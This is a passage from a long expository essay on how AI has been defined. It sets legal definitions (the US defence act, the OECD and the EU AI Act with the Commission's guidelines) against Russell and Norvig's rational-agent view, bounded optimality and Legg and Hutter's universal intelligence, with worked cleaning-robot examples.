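Lawmakers were drafting similar lists at about the same time. The US government had no official definition of AI in January 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). Congress had told the Secretary of Defense to produce one by August and, in the meantime, had put a list in section 238(g) of the defence act for the 2019 budget year.

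The first item on the list is a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that improves as it receives more data. Others cover systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning or learning, systems "designed to think or act like a human", and techniques for approximating a cognitive task. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces the fifth item, a system "designed to act rationally", including a software agent or robot that achieves goals through means such as perceiving, reasoning, learning and acting.

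Congress thus drew on several of Russell and Norvig's kinds of definition without choosing between them. The fifth item combines a standard of success with a list of abilities, much as the Expert Group did, but the words "designed to" extend it to systems that fall short of that standard. A robot that cleans badly may still be designed to act rationally, so its poor performance doesn't exclude it from the definition. The weakness of the list is its breadth. Taken literally, its first item covers a thermostat, which works in unpredictable weather without supervision.

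The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy countries, began work on a definition in 2018. Its experts decided to define an "AI system" instead of AI, because policymakers can do more with the narrower term. Their 2019 definition described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of "human-defined" objectives. According to the OECD (2024), member countries approved a revised version in November 2023, which drops "human-defined" and refers to "explicit or implicit objectives".

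The likely reason is in an OECD web article, *What Is AI?*, which shares its title with Russell and Norvig's section. The article describes several ways a system can get an objective. A developer can write the objective into the program, as with a game-playing system. A system can also follow rules whose purpose the program doesn't state. For example, a driving system might have a rule to stop at red lights but nothing about avoiding accidents. A language model gets its objectives from training data, and the engineers may not know what they are. Some systems, such as recommenders, gradually learn what their users want.

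A human defines the objective in the first case and arguably in the second. That is hard to claim of a language model, so under the old wording a company might have argued that its model had no human-defined objective and was therefore not an AI system. The OECD still maintains that the setting of objectives "can always be traced back to a human", even when the system develops sub-objectives or sets objectives for other systems. Five years earlier, the Expert Group took the simpler view that AI systems receive their goals from humans and do not define their own.

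The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, follows the OECD's revised wording closely. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" for explicit or implicit objectives. The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, so long as they can affect physical or virtual surroundings.

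In the OECD's and the EU's definitions, perception has become input, reasoning has become inference, and action has become output that can affect something. The word "best" has disappeared. Neither definition requires a system to choose well, although the Commission's own advisers had called AI systems first and foremost rational. This is surely right for a law, because a program that assesses benefit claims badly does at least as much harm as one that assesses them well, and a definition that covered only competent systems would exempt the worst ones.

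The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change its definition of an AI system. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the changes, in force since 27 July, as the first formal set of amendments. In the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the only changes to Article 3 are a new definition of "safety component" and two definitions of smaller companies.

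### Objectives and intended purposes

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret Article 3(1) by distinguishing explicit from implicit objectives. The developer encodes an explicit objective directly, for example as a cost function for the system to minimise. An implicit objective is not stated but can be deduced from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, and it may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

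The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives from its *intended purpose*. In its example, the objectives of a company's internal assistant might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help one department with particular tasks. The assistant can meet its objectives perfectly and still not serve that purpose, because the purpose also depends on things outside the system, such as the instructions for use and how the assistant fits into the department's work.

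This is close to the distinction between a robot vacuum cleaner's goal of a clean floor and its owners' purpose of having air they can both breathe. But the legal notion of purpose is narrower. The Act defines it as the use "for which an AI system is intended by the provider", so only the manufacturer's purpose counts. Relieving the couple's allergy or removing evidence for a burglar is part of the cleaner's intended purpose only if the manufacturer had it in mind.

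The 2026 amendments show that EU law places judgements about purpose in its prohibitions rather than in its definition of an AI system. They ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such images, or if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A person or company using a system breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of making them. The test does not consider the system's objective, which might only be to produce a picture that matches a written request. A system with a bad purpose still counts as an AI system, since otherwise the ban would not apply to the systems it was written for.

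The reference to objectives barely narrows the definition. Anyone can deduce from a thermostat's behaviour that its objective is to keep the room warm. Article 3(1) does not require a court to settle whether a language model has goals in any deeper sense. Nearly all the narrowing comes from the word "infers", which the Commission calls an indispensable condition.

### What the Commission leaves out

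Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the AI Act, contrasts AI systems with simpler traditional software and with systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Commission uses it to exclude a range of programs from the definition of AI. Some of these exclusions are easy to accept, such as those of a database that finds everyone who bought a product last month and a program that uses last week's average temperature as its forecast for tomorrow.

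Other exclusions are more surprising. The Commission mentions linear regression and logistic regression, which predicts a probability, under the heading of systems that improve mathematical optimisation. It excludes these systems because, although they can infer, they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It suggests that a method's use over many years is one sign of this. It also lists a minimax chess program among systems based on "classical heuristics", because such a program can assess positions without first learning from data.

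A few pages earlier, however, the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something an AI system. Minimax is a textbook search method. Learning from data can't explain the difference between the two passages, because the Commission also gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, and those worked from rules that doctors had supplied and did rather less of their own reasoning than a chess program does.

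The OECD's experts, whose definition the EU largely borrowed, take the opposite view. In *What Is AI?*, they treat IBM's Deep Blue as an example of AI that engineers built by hand. People gave it the rules of chess, but the rules only determine which moves are legal. Its good moves came largely from "its prodigious ability to reason about future trajectories in the game". This seems the better reading of "infers how to generate outputs". The Commission might reply, as it says at the start of its guidelines, that they should not be applied mechanically and that each system needs its own assessment. That is reasonable for borderline cases, but a minimax chess program is one of the most standard examples of AI in the textbooks.

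Regression raises a similar difficulty. One of the Commission's examples of an AI system is an email spam filter that learns from messages people have marked as spam. Engineers can build a simple spam filter with logistic regression. That filter would be an AI system according to one passage and, on a natural reading, basic data processing according to another.

Critics noticed these problems when the Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the exclusion covers regression only when it serves to improve mathematical optimisation, so a regression that helps decide who is eligible for public benefits would still be an AI system. ICCL also points out that, under Recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or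 modelling", so any one of the three should be enough. It calls the appeal to how long a method has been in use "bizarre", and objects equally to excluding simple prediction systems on the basis of their performance. The Commission kept all the passages ICCL criticised in the version it adopted in July.

Lawyers who advise businesses also criticised the guidelines. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic behind the examples, although it expects many organisations to welcome the exclusion of regression. The Irish law firm Matheson's *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"* says the guidelines do not provide the legal certainty that businesses had hoped for.

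ICCL is right that a method's age should not matter, because a formula can unfairly refuse somebody benefits no matter when statisticians invented it. Its reading of the regression passage is plausible too, but the passage is so loosely worded that a company could defend the opposite reading in good faith. There is a decent case for some exclusion, since few people would call a trend line in a spreadsheet AI. But the Commission observes that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, because the duties depend mainly on what people use a system for. Counting regression as AI would therefore impose no requirements on most of its users, while the Act would still apply to the few who use it to make serious decisions about people.

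The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A pending case might give it a chance to do so. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers in which an expert witness used software to prepare a report. The Bulgarian court has asked, among other things, whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" can be a high-risk AI system when an expert uses it in this way. That question concerns the high-risk category rather than the definition in Article 3(1), so the judges may well answer it without settling what an AI system is.

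### The six test cases

The table below shows the results of applying the loop and the EU text to the six test cases. The middle column uses the broader reading of "reasoning", which counts any processing that selects an action.

| System | Perceives, reasons and acts? | AI system under the EU text? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, barely | No |
| Linear regression | No, it takes no action | Disputed |
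| Minimax chess program | Yes | No, according to the guidelines |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Depends on how engineers built it |
| Language model continuing text | Depends on whether writing is acting | Yes |
| The same model as a coding agent | Yes | Yes |

The two tests give different results because the loop concerns what a machine does while it is running, whereas the Commission looks largely at how people built it. The Commission takes the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to the building phase, when a system gets its way of working from data or from encoded knowledge. Its definition excludes a thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees, because the thermostat follows a rule that a person wrote. It would probably include a thermostat that learned when the family usually comes home, even though the room would feel much the same.

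Whether a robot vacuum cleaner counts as AI also depends on how it works. One that recognises dirt with a trained neural network very likely counts, but one that drives until it bumps into a wall and then turns by a fixed rule very likely doesn't. The first resembles a robot arm that learned to grasp objects by trial and error, which the Commission accepts. This difference may explain why researchers were so divided over the Roomba, although Krafft and colleagues did not ask them for their reasons in the survey.

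The chess program is the most telling of the six cases for a definition of AI as rational choice. It easily satisfies the loop and comes as close as any of them to choosing the best action for a goal. But if the Commission's reading is correct, choosing well for a goal is not enough to make something an AI system in European law, so a program that beats a grandmaster may not qualify even though a mediocre spam filter does.

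The language model is hard to fit into the loop at the last step. It takes in text and does a great deal of processing, but it is debatable whether adding a word to a passage is an action. The Expert Group would probably count it as one, because it allows software actuators and actions in the digital world. But it also requires a goal that somebody has given the system, and "continue this passage" is a rather minimal goal. The EU text avoids this difficulty because it counts content as an output, and the Commission names language models that predict the next word as an example.

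When the same model works as a coding agent, it completes the loop fully, because the test results it reads depend on the changes it has just made to the code. The loop therefore distinguishes two uses of the model that both fall under the definition in Article 3(1). The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, as distinct from the systems people build with them, but the Commission left that distinction out of its guidelines.

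## Drafting a definition from rational choice

The legal definitions of AI cover systems that choose badly, as laws should. Russell and Norvig instead define AI by how well a system chooses, with little regard for the method it uses. "Choosing well" needs an exact meaning before anyone can judge whether it is a good definition of intelligence.

### From percepts to the best action

A *percept* is whatever an agent takes in at one moment. Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner in a two-square world, where each percept is a location and a condition, such as "square A, dirty". The *percept sequence* is everything the agent has perceived so far. An agent's choice can depend on the whole sequence, but not on anything the agent hasn't perceived.

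The *agent function* pairs every possible percept sequence with an action. In principle, somebody could write it out as a table, with "A, dirty" next to "suck", "A, clean" next to "move right", and so on for longer sequences. The table would describe everything the agent does, but not how it works. The *agent program* is the code that produces this behaviour on a real machine, and very different programs can have the same agent function. For example, a calculator could look up square roots or compute them and display the same digits either way.

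We need a performance measure to judge whether the actions in the table are good. Russell and Norvig say it should score the state of the environment, not the agent's beliefs about it, because otherwise an agent could succeed by deluding itself. For example, a cleaning robot that earned points whenever its camera detected no dirt could get a perfect score by parking in a dark cupboard.

Whether an action is rational depends on the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge, the actions open to it and its percept sequence to date. For every possible percept sequence, a rational agent selects the action "expected to maximize its performance measure", given what it has perceived and what its designer built in. In the 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig called this an "ideal rational agent". They later dropped the word "ideal", which is a pity because hardly any real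 system meets the standard.

*Making Simple Decisions* (2011), a set of lecture slides on a later chapter of the textbook, gives the formula for the expected utility of an action:

EU(*a* | *e*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*, *e*) × U(*s*), summed over every possible outcome *s*

Here *a* is an action and *e* is the agent's evidence. P(*s* | *a*, *e*) is the probability of outcome *s* if an agent with evidence *e* takes action *a*, and U(*s*) is the utility of that outcome. Σ means adding up the products of probability and utility for all outcomes. The rational choice is the action with the highest total, written argmax EU(*a* | *e*).

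The formula has a utility function where the definition has a performance measure. According to another set of slides on the same chapter, also called *Making Simple Decisions*, if an agent's utility function correctly reflects its performance measure, then maximising expected utility gives it the highest possible performance, averaged over the environments it might be in. That condition may well not hold. For example, a cleaner whose utilities depend on the amount of dirt it collects can maximise them perfectly and still disappoint an owner who wants a clean floor.

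### When a rational choice turns out badly

Suppose a cleaning robot gains 8 points if it cleans a dirty floor and loses 2 if it cleans a clean one, which wastes electricity and disturbs the household. Staying still scores 0. If *p* is the probability that the floor is dirty, then

EU(clean) = 8*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 2

This is more than 0 when *p* is more than 0.2, so the robot should clean whenever the chance of dirt exceeds one in five. At a 0.3 chance of dirt, for example, cleaning is worth 8 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = 1.0 on average. The robot will clean many floors that are probably clean already, because removing dirt gains four times as much as a wasted run loses.

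Suppose the robot puts the chance of dirt in the hall at 0.3 and cleans, but the hall turns out to be clean already. It loses 2 points and would have done better to stay still. Its choice was still rational, because cleaning in such cases gains one point on average. A robot that stayed still on the same evidence would have chosen irrationally and been lucky. A single result is therefore weak evidence of whether a choice was rational.

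Russell and Norvig give the example of a pedestrian who crosses an empty Champs-Élysées to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner. They use it to distinguish rationality, which maximises expected performance, from perfection, which maximises actual performance. Nobody could build a perfect agent, they write, without a way to see the future.

This makes the standard fair, but also dependent on the agent's beliefs. If a manufacturer built a robot to be certain that halls are never dirty, staying still would be the rational choice for it. Russell and Norvig reduce the problem by requiring a rational agent to gather information and to learn as much as it can from what it perceives. They say that an agent lacks *autonomy* to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own perceptions. A dung beetle, for example, plugs its nest with a ball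 of dung. If somebody takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and mimes plugging the entrance, because evolution built in the assumption that the ball would still be there.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

It isn't obvious why an agent should care about the average. A cautious one might prefer to avoid the worst outcome. The usual justification is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It starts from preferences, without any numbers for how good things are, and concerns *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms about an agent's preferences:

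- *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability *p* and otherwise C is at least as good as one that gives A with probability *p* and otherwise C.

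The theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries made from them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique "up to positive linear transformation", which means that the only way to get another function that represents the same preferences is to multiply all the utilities by the same positive number and add the same constant to each.

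The robot's points show how numbers can be derived from preferences. Suppose all we know is that an agent likes cleaning a dirty floor best, cleaning a clean floor least, and staying still somewhere in between. We offer it lotteries between the best and worst outcomes and find that it is indifferent between staying still and a lottery with a 0.2 chance of the best. If we assign the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, staying still must have a utility of 0.2. Multiplying each utility by 10 and subtracting 2 gives the original points of −2, 8 and 0.

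The standard argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money indefinitely. Someone who prefers a quiet cleaner to a fast one, a fast one to a cheap one, and a cheap one to a quiet one should be willing to pay a little for each swap. After three swaps, they will own the original cleaner again and have less money.

The other axioms are more doubtful. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare, for instance, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* calls this kind of decisiveness "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality".

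The economist Maurice Allais found a difficulty for independence in the 1950s. In one version, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, their first choice implies that 0.34 × U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and their second implies that it is smaller, so no utility function fits both. Yet it doesn't seem foolish to dislike a small risk of leaving with nothing when one could have had $2,400 for sure.

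The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality" and lists such aversion to risk as one of four major challenges to it. The others are infinite value, incomparable goods and imprecise probabilities. The designer of a robot vacuum cleaner can ignore these challenges, but they are harder to ignore in a definition meant to cover every intelligent machine.

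Even if all four axioms are right, the theorem does not show that a rational agent calculates utilities. *Decision Theory*, another encyclopedia article, says that rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize" expected utility. The formula is a way to assess choices, and an agent can make those choices by any method. The two-square cleaner, for example, does well with a single rule.

The theorem also doesn't determine which utilities an agent should have. The robot whose decision stage a technician wired backwards vacuums clean floors and ignores dirty ones, but its choices are consistent. If we swap the 8 and the −2, it maximises expected utility just as a working robot does. Checking its choices for consistency therefore can't show that anything is wrong with it. That requires an outside performance measure, which is why Russell and Norvig's definition includes one.

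So the theorem supports the definition less directly than people sometimes assume. It is probably most useful to the designer. Choosing between two robots means choosing between two lotteries over clean and dirty floors, and a designer whose own preferences satisfy the axioms will want the robot with the higher average utility. But the theorem takes the probabilities as given, and a robot isn't told the chance of dirt in the hall. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used a longer list of axioms to derive both a utility function and a set of probabilities that represent the agent's beliefs.

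### Researchers' reasons for the definition

In 1983, the computer scientist Jon Doyle proposed defining AI as the computational study of rational behaviour. In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992), he predicted that the economic theory of rationality would be as important as logic for getting machines to reason. Researchers who share this view have offered several reasons for it, some much better than others.

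Russell and Norvig define AI by rational action mainly because it covers more than correct inference, since a good guess can be rational when nothing is provable. They are right, but a definition this broad also includes some very simple devices. Their first edition discusses a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. The clock now shows the wrong time, yet they count it as acting rationally because it cannot perceive the journey. A thermostat with one thermometer and one switch may also be doing nearly the best it can. If devices like these can be rational, intelligence presumably requires more than rationality.

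They also value the definition's mathematical exactness. The formula is exact, but the numbers that go into it often aren't. Nobody can measure a couple's annoyance precisely enough to tell whether the penalty for a wasted run should be 2 or 4, yet the robot's decision can depend on the difference. With a penalty of 4, it should clean only when the chance of dirt exceeds one in three, so at 0.3 it should now stay still.

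Designers can derive a provably rational agent for a world of two squares. But Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, and Subramanian concede in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that "perfectly rational agents do not exist for non-trivial environments", because working out the best action takes time.

A further attraction is that engineers don't need a model of how people think. Copying people can mean copying habits that make a machine's choices worse. On average, people weigh a loss about 1.97 times as heavily as an equal gain, according to a meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues (2024) that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Suppose the robot's points are euros. A robot that copied this habit would treat a loss of 2 as a loss of nearly 4 and would not clean the floor at a 0.3 chance of dirt, although cleaning would gain money on average. The rational standard avoids this problem,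 but people still have to supply the 8 and the −2, so engineers need to understand what people want even if they can ignore how people reason.

Perhaps the best argument for the definition is that it separates the aim from the method. Russell and Subramanian begin with what an agent does and leave open "whether it thinks at all". The definition therefore covers robots like Rodney Brooks's, which have no central reasoning stage, and treats planning and logic as possible means to good action. This helps a research field, because researchers who moved from logic to probability and then to neural networks could describe all of it as work on the same problem.

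The drawback is that an agent that looks up every action in a ready-made table is then just as rational as one that works out what to do. In the first edition of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig estimate that such a table for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, so nobody could build one. But they accept that the table would produce the right behaviour, and they say it is not enough to object that it "can't be intelligent".

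They are less consistent about the clock. They imagine a manufacturer who foresees the owner's trip to Australia and builds in a mechanism that resets the hands at the right moment. The clock then does the right thing, but the intelligence, they write, "seems to belong to the clock's designer". Most people would surely agree, but this judgement depends on where the good behaviour comes from, and a standard that considers only actions can't support it. They try to bring the judgement back in by requiring autonomy.

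The last of the usual reasons for the definition is that it connects AI with other fields. Economists maximise utility, control engineers minimise a cost, and statisticians minimise a loss, so a result in one field often carries over to another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces the influence of rational choice theory and statistical decision theory on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. It also lists difficulties with defining people's values as preferences: people disagree with one another, change their minds and sometimes want to harm others, and it is hard to infer what they want from what they do.

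The shared mathematics also makes it harder to say where AI ends. Linear regression minimises squared error. If its prediction is treated as an action and the error as negative utility, it counts as choosing the best available action, and so do many routine statistical calculations. Wang wanted a definition of AI to separate the field from its neighbours, which the rational-choice definition does rather poorly.

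### Choosing with limited time and memory

The formula for expected utility leaves out the cost of computation. Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person who bets on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, because its value follows from things the person already knows. This would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize.

Herbert Simon, a co-author of the General Problem Solver, had proposed a remedy in 1955. He wanted economists to replace the perfect rationality of "economic man" with behaviour that is possible given the information and "computational capacities" that real organisms have. He later called this *bounded rationality*. One of his examples was chess, where finding the best move by following every line of play to the end would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

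Simon's best-known suggestion is *satisficing*, which means setting a level that is good enough and taking the first option that reaches it. A robot might accept the first route it finds that covers the flat in under half an hour. Engineers often combine satisficing with optimizing, for example by choosing the most accurate program among those that keep false alarms and running time below a fixed limit. Russell and Subramanian think satisficing describes many real decision makers well, but they object that Simon offered no general account of how to design one. Satisficing also provides no way to choose the limit, such as 30 minutes rather than 25.

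Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards of rationality. An agent has *perfect rationality* if it takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, as though thinking took no time. It has *calculative rationality* if it eventually reaches the choice that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent has *metalevel rationality* if it finds the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, taking into account the time spent thinking. It has *bounded optimality* if it runs the program that does best on a given machine.

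The cleaning robot can show how they differ. It has photographed the hall and puts the chance of dirt at 0.3. It could clean straight away, which is worth 1.0 on average, or first run a slower analysis of the same photograph. Assume that the analysis is never wrong. Three times in ten it finds dirt, and the robot cleans and gains 8. Otherwise the robot stays still and gains nothing. The average is 2.4, minus the value of the time and electricity the analysis uses. If that value is 1, the robot should run the analysis, because the remaining 1.4 is more than 1.0. If it is 1.5, only 0.9 remains, and the robot should clean without the analysis. The robot should use at most 1.4 worth of time and electricity on the analysis, because that is the average loss it avoids by not cleaning clean floors.

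A perfectly rational robot never faces this decision, since it would know at once everything the photograph implied. A calculatively rational one runs the analysis even if the computing subtracts 1.5 from its total. A robot with metalevel rationality makes the comparison and skips the analysis when it would take too much computing, but the comparison takes computing too. If the analysis subtracts 1 and deciding whether to run it subtracts another 0.5, the robot ends up with 0.9 and would have done better to start cleaning. Russell and Subramanian observe that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem.

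If the second look meant taking another photograph, the ordinary formula could handle it, because that is another action that uses resources and produces a result. The difficulty arises only when the robot thinks harder about evidence it already has.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to stop looking for the best action or the best train of thought and to look for the best program. Let *M* be a machine and **E** a set of environments it might face, each with a probability. *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the average utility that program *l* achieves across those environments when it runs on *M*. The bounded-optimal program is

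*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* that can run on *M*

The corresponding formula for perfect rationality is *f*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*f*, **E**), over all agent functions *f*. The formula does not include a machine, so the best function may be one that no machine could carry out in time.

Under bounded optimality, the engineer can decide in advance whether the robot should take a second look. Suppose every room the robot enters has a 0.3 chance of dirt and the slow analysis takes ten seconds. If each second subtracts 0.1 from the reward, the engineer should install a program that always runs the analysis, but if the penalty is 0.15 per second, a program that cleans straight away is better. Russell and Subramanian prove that, among simple programs that run a series of ready-made decision rules, the best one consists of a single rule when the penalty per second is fixed.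 It is the rule with the highest expected reward after subtracting the penalty for its running time.

They also consider a machine that reads postcodes and must put each letter in the right bin before the next one arrives. Suppose one rule takes seven seconds and has an expected reward of 0.7 if it finishes in time, while another takes five seconds and has an expected reward of 0.5. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds. The slower rule finishes in time in 30% of cases, so its overall expected reward is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The faster rule finishes in time in 50% of cases, so its overall expected reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which makes it the better choice even though it is less accurate.

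Bounded optimality, unlike perfect rationality, is always possible in principle, because some program must be the best one for any given machine. That program can be very hard to find. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify which of them plays the best chess. Russell, in *Defining Intelligence*, recommends starting with very restricted machines and environments, where researchers can solve the problem. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey of the field, concludes that bounded optimality is arguably the best of the four standards but hard to achieve in practice. Russell and Subramanian offer a weaker standard that is easier to meet. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it would match the best program on the original machine.

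Bounded optimality is a strange definition of intelligence because it compares a program only with others that could run on the same machine. A simple thermostat can run very few programs, and the one it runs may well be the best of them. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is almost certainly not the best its computer could run. The thermostat would therefore count as intelligent and the chess program would not.

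Russell and Subramanian avoid this result by defining the field instead. They suggest that AI is the study of bounded optimality, particularly in complex environments and on reasonably powerful computers, though they concede that this definition "may, or may not, stand the test of time". It has held up fairly well as a research aim. Engineers who train a neural network of a fixed size search for the settings that score best on average, which is close to choosing a program for a machine. They can rarely show that they have found the best settings.

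### Intelligent people who fall short, and success without thought

The philosopher Philipp Koralus argues against the idea that intelligence is simply this kind of rationality. In the student thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan sets out two of Koralus's arguments from the book *Reason and Inquiry* (2022) and considers how a defender of the idea might answer them.

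One problem with bounded optimality is what Koralus calls *cognitive slack*. Almost any adult could do at least slightly better, by their own standards, by thinking some things through a little more, with no real downside. So hardly anyone runs the best program their brain allows, yet most people are intelligent. Wang's rule is that if the average person doesn't meet a definition of intelligence, it defines something else. By that rule, bounded optimality can't define intelligence.

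Guan adds the example of Peter, who has to find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4 centimetres. He doesn't know Pythagoras's theorem, so he carefully draws the triangle and measures it. Once somebody teaches him the theorem, he can answer in seconds. His brain has barely changed, so a better program was available all along, but drawing the triangle was still intelligent.

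The example works against bounded optimality but is less effective against Russell and Norvig's definition, which judges a choice by what the agent knows. Given what Peter knew, drawing the triangle may have been his best option. Guan anticipates this reply and objects that it would require a theory of machine knowledge, including whether a machine can have knowledge without understanding. That requirement seems too strong, because an engineer who gives a robot a map of the flat can say what information it starts with without settling whether it understands the map.

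Cognitive slack is a more lasting problem for the textbook definition, because people often choose badly even given what they know. The natural response is to treat rational choice as an ideal, so that a system is more intelligent the closer it comes to that ideal but doesn't have to be perfect. But this makes intelligence depend on how well an agent does, which leads to Koralus's other argument.

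He compares two people by how fast their wealth grows. One owns a house in an up-and-coming neighbourhood and is in a persistent vegetative state. The other is a talented entrepreneur whose wealth grows steadily but slightly more slowly from businesses. By this measure the house-owner performs better, even though he or she does no thinking.

A defender can fairly reply that the house-owner hasn't done anything, so the growth isn't their performance. Guan therefore changes the case. Mary is conscious and healthy, knows nothing about investment, and keeps her house because she believes that things she loves go up in value. The house makes her a fortune. Part of the answer is that success is different from rationality, as the example of the robot in the spotless hall showed. If Mary had no evidence that prices would rise, she was merely lucky. But suppose she had good evidence, such as new shops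 and a new railway station, and still kept the house only because of her belief about things she loves. Keeping it then had the highest expected value on her evidence, so her choice must count as rational under a standard based only on the action taken.

The best reply, which Guan also gives, is that an intelligent action is different from an intelligent agent, and that we should judge an agent over many situations. Russell and Norvig's definition already does this because it requires the right action for every possible percept sequence. Mary would have kept the house even if the council had announced a motorway through the garden, which the entrepreneur would have noticed. Her rule would also serve her badly with a beloved old car.

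Guan objects that somebody has to choose the situations, and that a narrow selection can mislead. ChatGPT reportedly scored as high as 147 on verbal IQ tests within a month of its public release in late 2022. Yet when Guan talked to it, it agreed that "street" is the opposite of "road". That mistake does not show how current models would perform, but Guan's objection to narrow testing still holds.

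Considering a wide range of situations doesn't entirely fix the definition, because we still judge an agent against the actions open to it. Someone who cannot act at all has only one option and always takes it, and a clock is in much the same position. Both are as rational as possible in every situation, but neither achieves anything that takes intelligence. To rank the entrepreneur above the house-owner, we have to compare what each would achieve across the same range of situations, without adjusting for what each can do. That comparison measures ability, whereas rational choice as Russell and Norvig define it measures how well an agent uses the ability it has.

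## Measuring intelligence by goals achieved or by learning

Comparing what the entrepreneur and the house-owner would achieve across the same range of situations means choosing the situations and deciding how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid choosing situations by including every environment that a computer could simulate, but they still have to decide how much each one counts. Most of the problems with their measure come from that decision.

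### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good its current situation is. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but the environment determines what earns a reward, so the same agent can face tasks as different as playing chess and cleaning a floor. Animal training is similar, in that the animal always wants treats but can learn many tricks to get them.

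In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, one head is the most likely result, so always guessing one is the best strategy. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent would eventually notice and change its guess, so a measure that counts only reward still favours learning.

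An agent's score in one environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect to collect there, and Legg and Hutter include only environments where that total cannot exceed 1. Infinitely many environments remain, so they cannot all count equally. The simpler ones count more. The complexity of an environment, *K*, is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The *universal intelligence* of an agent *π* is

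Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ*

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter consider it intelligent to expect 10 and want a measure that rewards such expectations on average.

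Suppose there were only three environments and two agents:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and agent B scores 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.55. B is slightly more intelligent by this measure because its better results in the two more complex environments outweigh A's lead in the simplest one.

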